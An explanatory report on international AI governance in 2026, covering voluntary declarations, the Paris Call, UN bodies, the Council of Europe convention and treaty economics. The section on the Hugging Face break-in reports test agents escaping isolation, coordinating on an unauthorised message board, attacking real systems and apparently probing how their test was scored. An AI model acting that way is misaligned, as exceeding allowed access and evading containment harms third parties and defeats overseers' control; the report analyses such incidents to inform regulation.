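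Most people who favour the voluntary route like its speed, but they agree on little else. The US government rejects international control of AI on principle. Japan and the UK have signed the Council of Europe convention, so they have no general objection to treaties, but they want to keep their own methods of regulation. China offers developing countries training and a new organisation. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants more regulation and wants her country to have the computers and skills to carry it out.

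### Early rules and early mistakes

The most cautious argument against a treaty is that governments don't yet understand AI well enough to write one. Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, made this argument in October 2023 when he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. He announced an institute to test AI models and left legislation for later.

The pace of change partly supports him. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, summarises an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months. Over a two-year negotiation, the tasks would become between about 11 times (2^(24/7)) and 64 times (2^(24/4)) as large. The finished treaty would then have to cover systems very different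 from those the negotiators had in mind at the start.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months. The EU could make both changes through its own legislature, without the consent of treaty partners.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties rather than repealing them, so the delay doesn't show that they were a mistake. The argument is much stronger against some rules than others. A cap on training computation can become outdated within a year, while a duty to report serious accidents would probably still make sense in 2035. Treaty drafters can also let members change the technical numbers by vote, as under the Montreal Protocol.

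The UN panel also described the opposite danger, that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. If capabilities double every few months, a bad rule becomes outdated faster, but governments also have less time to add a missing one. A bad rule does damage only until governments correct it, but some harms treaty supporters fear would be permanent. This favours a treaty that is easy to revise, though governments are often reluctant to let others change their obligations by majority vote.

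### Innovation and the American position

President Trump gave the bluntest rejection of a treaty, telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his country wanted no part in what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). He said his government would encourage the technology and watch it closely. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation to a summit in Delhi in February, had already said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Aletihad, 2026). On the same day, the United States and India promised to pursue an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

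One part of this argument is that AI may speed up medical research and improve hurricane forecasts, so a rule that delays such tools by two years also harms people, although nobody will be able to identify them. The other part is that if American companies have to slow down and Chinese ones don't, the world may get equally powerful AI from a government that Washington trusts less.

The experience of Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most leading models, offers some evidence for the point about rivals. The company said in its annual report that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre computing market by the end of its 2026 financial year, and that its absence had helped competitors build larger networks of customers and developers, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Participants in the Brookings discussion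 also noted that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable.

Nvidia's experience shows the effect of restricting one side, since Washington's export controls apply to sales by American companies. A treaty that China also kept would slow both countries. The rivalry argument therefore applies to one-sided limits, or to a treaty that the other side might secretly break. The argument about lost benefits does apply to a universal treaty, but its strength depends on what the treaty restricts. A ban on models that help people make pathogens would do little harm to hurricane forecasting, while a halt to all large training runs might do a lot.

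Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both support continued investment and fast development, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. In September, Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His example shows that a company can delay a model without a treaty, but not that its competitors will do the same. Both men also have a commercial interest, because a cap on computation would limit demand for Nvidia's chips and the size of Meta's models.

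In a video message to a UN summit in Barbados in November, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that its spread needed to speed up, especially in the global South (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). These statements are compatible because a clinic in Ghana can start using an existing model without anyone training a more powerful one. A treaty that restricted only frontier AI therefore need not slow AI's spread.

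The US government sometimes restrains its own companies. It delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Tanner and colleagues report that several countries in Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains, then wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Trump mainly objects to other countries having a say. In June he signed an executive order that allows developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing and does not specify what the agencies should test.

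The White House Accord of 29 September takes the same approach. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported in September that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, but it has no legal force. It gives other governments no role, although people in almost every country use the signatories' products.

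This approach has support abroad. In June, 34 other countries signed a pro-growth statement with the United States, and ten new partners, including the EU, joined Pax Silica. But signing the statement does not commit a government to Trump's view of treaties. The EU also ratified the Council of Europe convention that spring.

### Room for different national approaches

Some governments accept that countries should cooperate on AI risk but do not want common rules. After the Paris meeting in November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges on risk assessment and said that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance and cooperation and imposes no fines. A treaty that required licences would force Japan to build a licensing system, which its parliament has chosen not to do.

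UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute. He plans to give AI a prominent place when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and wants progress on international standards and more use of AI on problems such as disease. A standard can become common practice without a treaty if enough buyers and regulators ask for it.

Suppose the Japanese institute finds that a new American model is unusually good at breaking into banking software. It publishes the results that would not help criminals, in a format other countries have agreed on. The European Commission could use them to demand changes under the AI Act, Japan could issue guidance to companies, and a country with no AI law could advise its banks to wait before buying the model. Each government would act under its own law, and none would have to repeat the test. However, if the developer and the US government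 disagreed with the findings, the arrangement could not stop the release, and a criminal could then use the model against a bank in Tokyo.

The Hiroshima AI process is the longest-running attempt at cooperation without a new treaty. The G7 began it under Japan's presidency in 2023 and produced principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing systems before release, reporting their limits and protecting them against theft. Companies that take part answer a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes the answers. Governments may turn any of this into law but are not required to.

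The process has continued, though with less political attention. Officials updated its reporting framework in May 2026 to include more data sources, but the texts that G7 leaders adopted in Évian a month later did not mention it. A voluntary process depends on each year's host wanting to promote it, and France, the 2026 host, was preparing one of its own.

China makes a different argument about sovereignty. In a speech in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Xi, like Trump, talks about independence from foreign pressure, but he spoke while the United States was limiting chip exports, so his complaint was about foreign restrictions on China, including Trump's. He also called for AI to remain under human control.

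### Computing power and skills first

The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to the UN panel, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, pointed out in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that high-income countries have 500 computer-security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Many governments also cannot test models that companies have built in other countries.

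Such a government could ratify a treaty that requires independent audits but be unable to carry one out. Relying on foreign tests would not fully solve this problem, because AI models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply with it in Haitian Creole, and testers in London or San Francisco may never discover this.

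Mottley argues that safety and inclusion go together, because a country that can't understand or regulate an AI system can't protect its people from it. She also wants to invest in local infrastructure, data and training so that AI reflects local priorities, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. She supports restrictions too. She agreed with an interviewer that Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and that a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She wants the right to disconnect to be a condition of sale.

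Other leaders from the global South go further. At the UN in September, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil said it would be "an unforgivable historical omission" not to regulate AI and the big technology companies. He therefore does not seem to be among those who would delay rules until poorer countries have caught up.

The best evidence that governments want capacity-building (training and equipment) first comes from consultations for a UN meeting in July, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first. But the published summary does not separate rich governments from poor ones, and a government that ranks capacity-building first may also want a treaty.

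Treaty supporters can answer that one agreement could provide both. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits, and its members later set up a fund to help pay for substitutes. Several of CIGI's proposed protocols have the same aim. A voluntary scheme might get equipment to people sooner, but it depends on donors. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that the UN's AI training network had 27 centres, but the global fund Secretary-General António Guterres wants was still a proposal.

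### China's new organisation

On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. It is meant to promote international cooperation and make sure AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The next day Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars.

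WAICO is only partly an example of cooperation without a treaty. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the founding agreement a treaty, which is probably right, since governments normally create intergovernmental organisations by treaty. However, press accounts describe an institution and its aims and mention no limits on AI systems. China has shown that it will use a treaty to organise cooperation on AI, but not that it would use one to restrict its own developers.

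At the Brookings discussion, held a week after the signing under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous, some participants said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also said it had no Western and few African participants. The claim about African participants looks doubtful, because the news site Arab48 counted ten African founders, more than a third of the total, along with twelve from Asia and others including Brazil, Russia and Serbia. The criticism about commitments is better supported. Speakers thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing AI models that anyone can download than through diplomacy.

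### The Delhi declaration

The Delhi summit in February 2026 produced the voluntary text with the widest support. Eighty-six countries signed it (Al Jundi, *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit*, 2026), including the United States, which had refused to sign the previous year's summit statement because it thought regulation could hold back innovation. India delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures.

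The declaration commits them to very little. On safety, it describes a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" as important. It also supports retraining workers and stresses the importance of energy-efficient AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed it as "another round of generic voluntary promises", quoted in The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. She thought Washington's signature showed that the AI industry approved of the text. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned on AI safety, was a little less critical, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential" in Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026).

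Campaigners made a similar criticism of the Council of Europe convention, and a voluntary text still faces the trade-off between strong duties and wide membership. But governments can change their minds more easily about a voluntary text, and the United States went from refusing to sign to signing within a year.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call is narrower and more specific than the Delhi declaration. It focuses on frontier models and sets separate tasks for developers, governments and researchers. The English text in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) uses firm verbs for some promises and much weaker ones for others.

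| Subject | Who promises, and how firmly | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Governments, researchers and developers "are committed" | Create a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control |
| Test results | All signatories "agree" | Publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format, and create a shared public repository |
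| Disclosure | Developers "commit" | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Outside testing | Developers "commit", "where appropriate" | Support evaluation by qualified independent experts |
| Shutdown | Developers "commit" | Have mechanisms to stop model operations "within their control", including in training and internal use |
| Incident alerts | Signatories "recognize the value" | Strengthen existing reporting, and explore whether a new mechanism would help |
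| Liability | Governments "recognize the need" | Clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Whistleblowers | Governments "commit" | Offer confidential channels and protection from retaliation |

The shutdown promise is unusually broad because it covers unreleased models. It would apply to tests like the one that led to the July attack on Hugging Face. The Council of Europe convention largely omits this stage of development.

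But developers can use a shutdown mechanism only on models "within their control". Once a company publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, anyone can run a copy that the company can't switch off. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, two of the signatories, release some of their models this way. The developers acknowledged the risk that people might remove a model's safeguards, but they promised nothing specific about it. They also promised outside testing only where appropriate, in proportion to the risk and in line with existing practice.

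The Dutch ministry lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK as the governments that signed on 9 November. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Early counts differed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported six countries and ten companies, including the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers by 20 November, and three days later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

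Several of the most important governments and companies did not sign at the start, including the US, China, Google and Meta. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the meeting. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets, which would make the Call much less voluntary for them.

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) objected that the Call has no effective means of enforcement. Stanciuc's report also noted that the Call sets no shared limits on risk. If two companies found the same dangerous ability in their models, one could stop and the other could release its model, and both could claim to have kept their commitments under the Call as long as they disclosed the risk and had a way to switch the model off. CeSIA helps run the red-lines campaign, so it was judging the Call against the binding prohibitions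 it wants.

An earlier voluntary text partly supports the objection. In Seoul in 2024, companies including Google and Meta promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not add a common threshold.

According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the French presidency replies that the Call brings together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response for the first time. "For the first time" seems generous after Seoul. Having governments and companies in one text is still useful, because a shared testing framework needs the developers' models and the institutes' testers, and an incident alert is of little use if only one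 side receives it. The Call also came less than five months after the lunch in Évian, and it remains open to new signatories. If the signatories build the repository and agree on test methods, treaty negotiators could use both later, though CeSIA would still be right that the Call doesn't specify when a developer should stop.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has two newer bodies for AI, and neither can impose a duty on anyone. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members from all regions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. Its task is to give governments a common account of the evidence. The chairs made no policy recommendations in its first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the science. Japan, Brazil and the United States can therefore use the same report without accepting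 one another's policies.

Governments discuss what to do about AI at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 UN members, as well as companies, researchers and civil society. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. The United States sent an official who emphasised adoption and economic growth, while the EU warned against a race to the bottom.

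Before the meeting, NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from a New York University research centre, proposed that the Dialogue work towards a "roadmap". One annex would set out a common framework for testing frontier models, which the scientific panel would help develop. This is probably the most ambitious version of the third position, since it would give every country a shared method without a treaty. However, some participants in the Brookings discussion found the first session abstract and high-level. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

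Guterres asked for more than discussion in Geneva. He appealed for worldwide controls and said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust", Johnson reported for UN News in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. IISD, a sustainable-development research institute, listed his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. By November, he was asking for a framework.

### The Bridgetown summit

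Guterres and Mottley hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Xinhua reported in Chinese that more than 250 delegates attended from governments, companies, universities, safety institutes and civil society. By then a government could have signed the Delhi declaration, the Paris Call and the Nordic appeal for human control of frontier AI. Support for the Nordic appeal had grown from 22 governments to 32, plus the European Commission. France had not joined that appeal when it began in September, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted, and seven weeks later France had its own text. In Bridgetown, Guterres complained that protections remained fragmented.

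He proposed a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework that would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice. He also wanted governments to be open about serious incidents and near misses so they could learn from one another. UN News quoted him asking states to "begin discussions", while Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted them to develop the framework within a year. Talks alone would meet the first request, but the second would require states to have developed the framework by November 2027.

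The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, to give countries a basic level of computing power. They also called for stronger institutions to respond to AI risks, and Mottley said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. The Call creates no duties for the states that attended.

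None of this was a treaty negotiation. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses of AI off the agenda. The United States sent a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected experts from China. Gill said in advance that the proposed framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. A UN Secretary-General can call for a treaty, but only states can negotiate one, usually after the General Assembly or a group of governments agrees to start.

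Opponents of a treaty can argue with some justification that the summit supports their position. Gill explicitly ruled out regulation, and Guterres said that no single model would suit every country, which is close to Takaichi's position. Much of the Call to Action is about investment, the priority of governments that want to build capacity first. Even the Trump administration could accept a framework that lets each country adopt only the parts it wants, though it has not promised to.

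Treaty supporters can point to other parts of the same proposal, in which Guterres calls for a "common foundation", independent oversight and a deadline. Treaties have often grown out of non-binding texts. Mottley said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have a lot of influence over which version of the proposal survives. He has said he will advise his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI.

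Independent evaluators need access to a model before its release, so governments writing the framework's section on oversight will have to decide whether developers may refuse it. If developers may refuse, the framework will add little to the Paris Call, under which companies support outside testing "where appropriate". If governments must be able to compel access, most will need new laws, and a promise to one another to pass those laws would be close to a treaty, even if they didn't call it one.

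## Whether the Council of Europe convention covers frontier AI risk

The Council of Europe convention's articles never mention frontier AI, general-purpose models or loss of control, so lawyers can argue either way about whether it already obliges governments to control the most capable AI models. If it does, supporters of binding rules may need only four more ratifications; otherwise, those ratifications could leave the most dangerous systems largely unchanged.

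### The wide reading

On the wide reading, the convention needs no special rule for frontier AI because it covers any AI system whose activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For example, it would cover a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because that threatens the right to life. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters applied the treaty to a system's whole lifecycle so that it would cover future risks as well as current ones. They also drew on two voluntary texts about advanced AI, the Bletchley Declaration and the Hiroshima code of conduct.

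The risk-management duty in Article 16 also supports this reading, because governments must take account of how severe and how probable the harm is. A government that required a careful assessment of software that handles welfare benefits, but none of a model that could disable hospitals, would be giving more attention to the less severe harm. The explanatory report says that developers should treat safety and security as core requirements, and that testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. Its guidance on human oversight recommends limits that a system cannot override, which comes close to describing protection against loss of control, but the guidance concerns systems that make or inform decisions affecting people's rights.

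The European Court of Human Rights has already applied human-rights law to industrial disasters. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), it held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip because the authorities knew of the danger and failed to act. The Court considered that the duty to protect life extends to any public or private activity that may endanger it. Article 4 of the AI convention requires AI activities to be consistent with human-rights obligations, so a European government that knew a model was dangerous and did nothing would have a weak legal defence.

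### The narrow reading

One reason to read the convention narrowly is that it sets no capability test or computation threshold, and no duty specific to powerful general-purpose models. The explanatory report states that the drafters did not intend to regulate AI technologies "as such" and kept to questions within the Council of Europe's mandate. The preamble mentions wider risks to health, the environment and employment, but only to "encourage the consideration" of them.

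Article 16 also requires governments to consider a system's "intended use". This works well for software that scores benefit claimants, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses, or to a loss of control, which nobody intends. The article's references to context and severity leave room to consider accidents and misuse, but a reluctant government could cite "intended use" to justify a narrow assessment. Stoyanova's conclusion that negotiators weakened the risk-based approach makes it harder to argue that they intended strict duties that the text does not state.

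### The study of twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) assessed the convention as part of a wider survey. It defines "middle powers" as places that have no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use AI, such as Japan, Brazil, Kenya, the UK and the EU. The researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for texts published by 30 July 2026, and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction.

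A text qualified if it defined general-purpose AI, or a recognised type of it such as generative AI. It could also qualify if its provisions responded to risks specific to such models. Two risks always met that test: loss of control, and significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team found 101 texts that qualified, and the Council of Europe convention was not one of them. It defines AI in general terms, mentions neither of the two risks, and applies its risk-management duty to AI systems at large. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the eight jurisdictions in their sample that negotiated or signed the convention gained no duty directed at general-purpose AI by doing so. (Eight is the right number if France and Germany count as part of the EU.)

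This result follows almost directly from the test. A search for laws about poison would miss a law against murder, even though that law applies to poisoners. The study is good evidence that the convention does not single out powerful models, but it does not show that the convention's general duties exclude them.

The study's findings about national law are a bigger problem for the wide reading. A Party can comply with much of the convention by keeping laws it already has, so the treaty may change little where those laws are weak. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, but only six were in binding law. Two of the six, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law, impose a duty on the company that built the model, although the paper's abstract credits only the EU. South Korea has not signed the convention, so the EU was the only signatory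 in the sample with a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

The EU's duty does not depend on the treaty either. The draft ratification decision in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) would have the EU implement the convention exclusively through its own law. The wide reading would require the other signatories to create duties that most of them have so far avoided.

### The Hugging Face break-in

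In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They appeared to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs.

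The convention was not in force in July 2026, but suppose that it had been and that the United States had ratified it.

OpenAI is a private company, so its treatment would have depended on the choice Article 3 gives each government. The United States would presumably have chosen "other appropriate measures", given its position in the negotiations. According to the explanatory report, addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it, but the US government might have pointed to OpenAI's own safety policy.

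The convention sets stricter rules for government testers than for private ones. The UK's institute is part of a ministry, so if the Uk ratifies the convention, the rules for public authorities will apply to its work, subject to the exclusions for research and national security. A private laboratory running the same tests might be subject only to an industry code.

The research exclusion would have been a harder obstacle. It covers work on systems not yet "made available for use", a phrase the convention does not define. A developer's engineers may use a model for months before any customer does, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as making it available. If the agents ran on a model OpenAI had already released, the exclusion would probably not have applied.

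The convention probably would have covered OpenAI's test. It applies even to an unreleased model if the testing is done in a way that has "the potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That OpenAI designed the test to be isolated seems a weak defence, because "potential" requires neither intent nor actual harm, and the danger in testing models that can hack is that the isolation might fail. An intrusion into a company's servers becomes a human-rights matter if it exposes people's private data.

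However, the duty to assess risks applies only to tests within the convention's scope, and nobody can tell whether a test is within scope without first considering its risks. A government that took the treaty seriously would have to require at least a quick check of every such test, although the text contains no such requirement.

The victim here was another American company, but the agents could as easily have attacked a hospital in Lyon. The convention does not require victims to live in the same country as the developer, so an American risk assessment could have included people in France. Those people would have found it much harder to get a remedy, because the convention ties remedies to each state's existing human-rights obligations, which generally protect people in its territory or under its control. In *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the European Court of Human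 Rights refused to let young people in Portugal hold other countries responsible for the effects of those countries' greenhouse-gas emissions. A patient in Lyon would probably face the same difficulty. France could have asked the United States for talks about the treaty, but it could not have forced a settlement.

Hacking agents also have military uses. Because the national-security exclusion depends on an activity's purpose, the convention would still have covered a commercial safety test even if an intelligence agency later bought the model. It would not have applied if the Pentagon had commissioned the test to develop a weapon. Many projects fall between these cases, and the government with an interest in secrecy would have been the first to decide whether the exclusion applied.

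### What the government would have owed

If the convention covered the test, the US government would have needed measures in place beforehand to identify, reduce, monitor and document the test's risks, and an independent body to oversee compliance. After the break-in, it would have had to seek to ensure that someone dealt adequately with any harm to people's rights, and that lessons from it informed later risk management. It would also have had to share relevant information with other Parties "as appropriate".

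The convention would not have required the government to make OpenAI report the incident by a deadline, warn Hugging Face, meet a particular standard of isolation or stop testing. It would have left the government to decide whether to impose a moratorium or ban.

A reporting deadline alone might not have helped much, because a company cannot report an escape it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report in August. Close monitoring during the test might have stopped the attack earlier. The convention mentions monitoring but does not specify how close it must be, or whether a person must be able to intervene immediately. One government could have used the treaty to impose strict rules on hacking tests, while another could have approved a company's existing procedures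 and reported that it had complied.

### Three ways to extend the convention

The Parties could interpret the existing text, amend it or add another treaty. Each route requires consent from different governments.

| Route | What the text permits | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The Conference of the Parties can make non-binding recommendations on what the convention means and how to apply it | The Parties, under procedures that they must first adopt by consensus |
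| Amendment | A Party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference can propose a change | The Committee of Ministers, then every Party |
| Protocol or linked treaty | The preamble allows "further instruments" on specific issues | For a Council of Europe protocol, normally the Committee of Ministers, then each state that joins; for a separate treaty, only the states that join |

Once the convention is in force, interpretation would probably be the quickest way to extend it to frontier AI risk. The Conference of the Parties could recommend that Parties treat hacking tests on powerful models as potentially interfering with human rights, and read "made available for use" to include use by a developer's own staff. It could also ask them to consider loss of control in every assessment of a frontier model.

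An interpretation could carry more legal weight if every Party agreed on it, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between its parties about its meaning. But no interpretation could remove a government's choice about how to deal with private companies, or turn a duty to exchange information "as appropriate" into a duty to do so within 24 hours.

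An amendment could do both. All Parties would have to agree to it, which would be easiest just after entry into force, when there might be only five. The Committee of Ministers, which represents all 46 Council of Europe members whether or not they have ratified, would also have to approve it. Early Parties would have to consider whether stricter duties would deter other governments from joining.

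An additional protocol looks more promising, because it would leave the convention unchanged and bind only the states that ratified it. It could require developers to isolate dangerous tests, report escapes and give independent evaluators access before release. The Committee of Ministers normally adopts a treaty text by two-thirds of the votes cast, if those votes are also a majority of all members, so no single government could veto the protocol at that stage. However, a large developer's home country could decline to join.

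The drafters of a protocol might even open it to states that have not ratified the main convention. The UN protocol on children in armed conflict is a precedent. The United States ratified it in 2002, although it has never ratified the parent treaty, the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The United States could in principle do the same with a frontier AI protocol, since it has already signed the Council of Europe convention. This would solve a legal problem, but the Trump administration opposes international control of AI.

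Military AI would be hard to regulate by any route within the Council of Europe, because the AI convention's exclusion of national defence repeats a limit in the organisation's founding statute. Deleting the exclusion would therefore not be enough. States that wanted common rules for military models would probably need a treaty negotiated elsewhere. Article 22 of the AI convention would not prevent this, because it lets Parties provide wider protection, and the explanatory report extends this to future international agreements.

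For civilian AI, the dispute is mostly about how Parties choose to apply the convention. Its wording is broad enough to cover a frontier model, and probably a dangerous test of one, but it lets governments decide how much to demand of developers. The EU's first report to the Conference, due within two years of the convention's entry into force, will give an early indication of whether governments will act on the wide reading. If the EU presents its enforcement of the AI Act's rules on powerful models as part of carrying out the treaty, and other Parties begin to impose similar duties, there will be some practice to support that reading. If the reports discuss only welfare software and chatbots, the narrow reading will describe the treaty better, even though the text permits more.

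## Whether a treaty can work without the United States and China

The Council of Europe convention binds only the states that join it. The United States has signed but is unlikely to ratify soon, and China would need an invitation that any Party could block. A new global convention would also bind only the states that join. Its drafters could make the duties light enough for both countries to accept, or make them strong and risk losing the two countries whose developers matter most.

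### Why most countries stay out

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Columbia University economist Scott Barrett studied when states choose to join a treaty. No world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in one, so he analyzed treaties that are "self-enforcing", meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

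In a simple version of his model there are N identical countries. Each can take an action, such as restraining its AI developers, that costs it *c* and gives every country, including itself, a benefit *b*. Because *b* is smaller than *c*, no country gains by acting alone. But *c* is smaller than N × b, so every country would be better off if they all acted.

Suppose *n* countries form a treaty and choose what is best for them as a group. If they act, each gets

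n × b − c,

and if they don't, each gets nothing. They will therefore act only if *n* is at least c/b.

The stable treaty has the smallest whole number of members that meets this condition. If one leaves, the rest are too few to gain from acting, so they stop, and the country that left also loses its gain. An outsider that joined would bear *c* and receive only one extra *b*, the benefit of its own action, so it stays out. In any larger treaty, a member can leave, avoid *c*, lose *b* and rely on the others to continue. Members keep leaving until the treaty shrinks to the stable size.

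With N = 100, b = 1 and c = 3.5, c/b is 3.5 and the stable treaty has four members.

| Countries that act | Net gain of each member | Gain of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 96.5 | no outsiders |

Once four countries have joined, a fifth would get 4 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so the treaty stays at four members. Each member then gets 0.5 and each outsider gets 4, whereas each of the 100 countries would get 96.5 if they all cooperated fully.

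The same numbers show what governments give up for wide membership. The four-member treaty produces a total gain of 386. If all 100 countries instead did just 4 per cent of the action, each would pay 0.14 and receive 4, and the total would again be 386. Each country would still gain by leaving, but only by 0.1 instead of 2.5, so the risk of embarrassment might keep it in. Full cooperation would produce 9,650, 25 times as much as either treaty.

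A penalty for staying out makes joining worthwhile if it is larger than c − b, or 2.5, which is what a country loses by joining. With a penalty of 2.6, the fifth country would get 1.4 outside and 1.5 inside. The same holds for every country after it, up to the hundredth. However, somebody has to impose the penalty and usually loses something by doing so, and four small countries could not do much harm to the other 96.

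### How AI differs

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, and the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If only four countries could act, and *b* and *c* were unchanged, the stable treaty would include all four. The other countries could contribute little beyond refusing to host developers trying to escape the limits. A treaty on frontier AI could therefore work without most governments much more easily than a climate treaty could, but it could hardly work without the United States.

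Countries also differ in how much they would lose through restraint and how much they think it would achieve. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered more than anything else, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Both opposed the general slowdown that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for. China might accept a duty to report accidents but refuse a slowdown, because reporting would hold back development much less.

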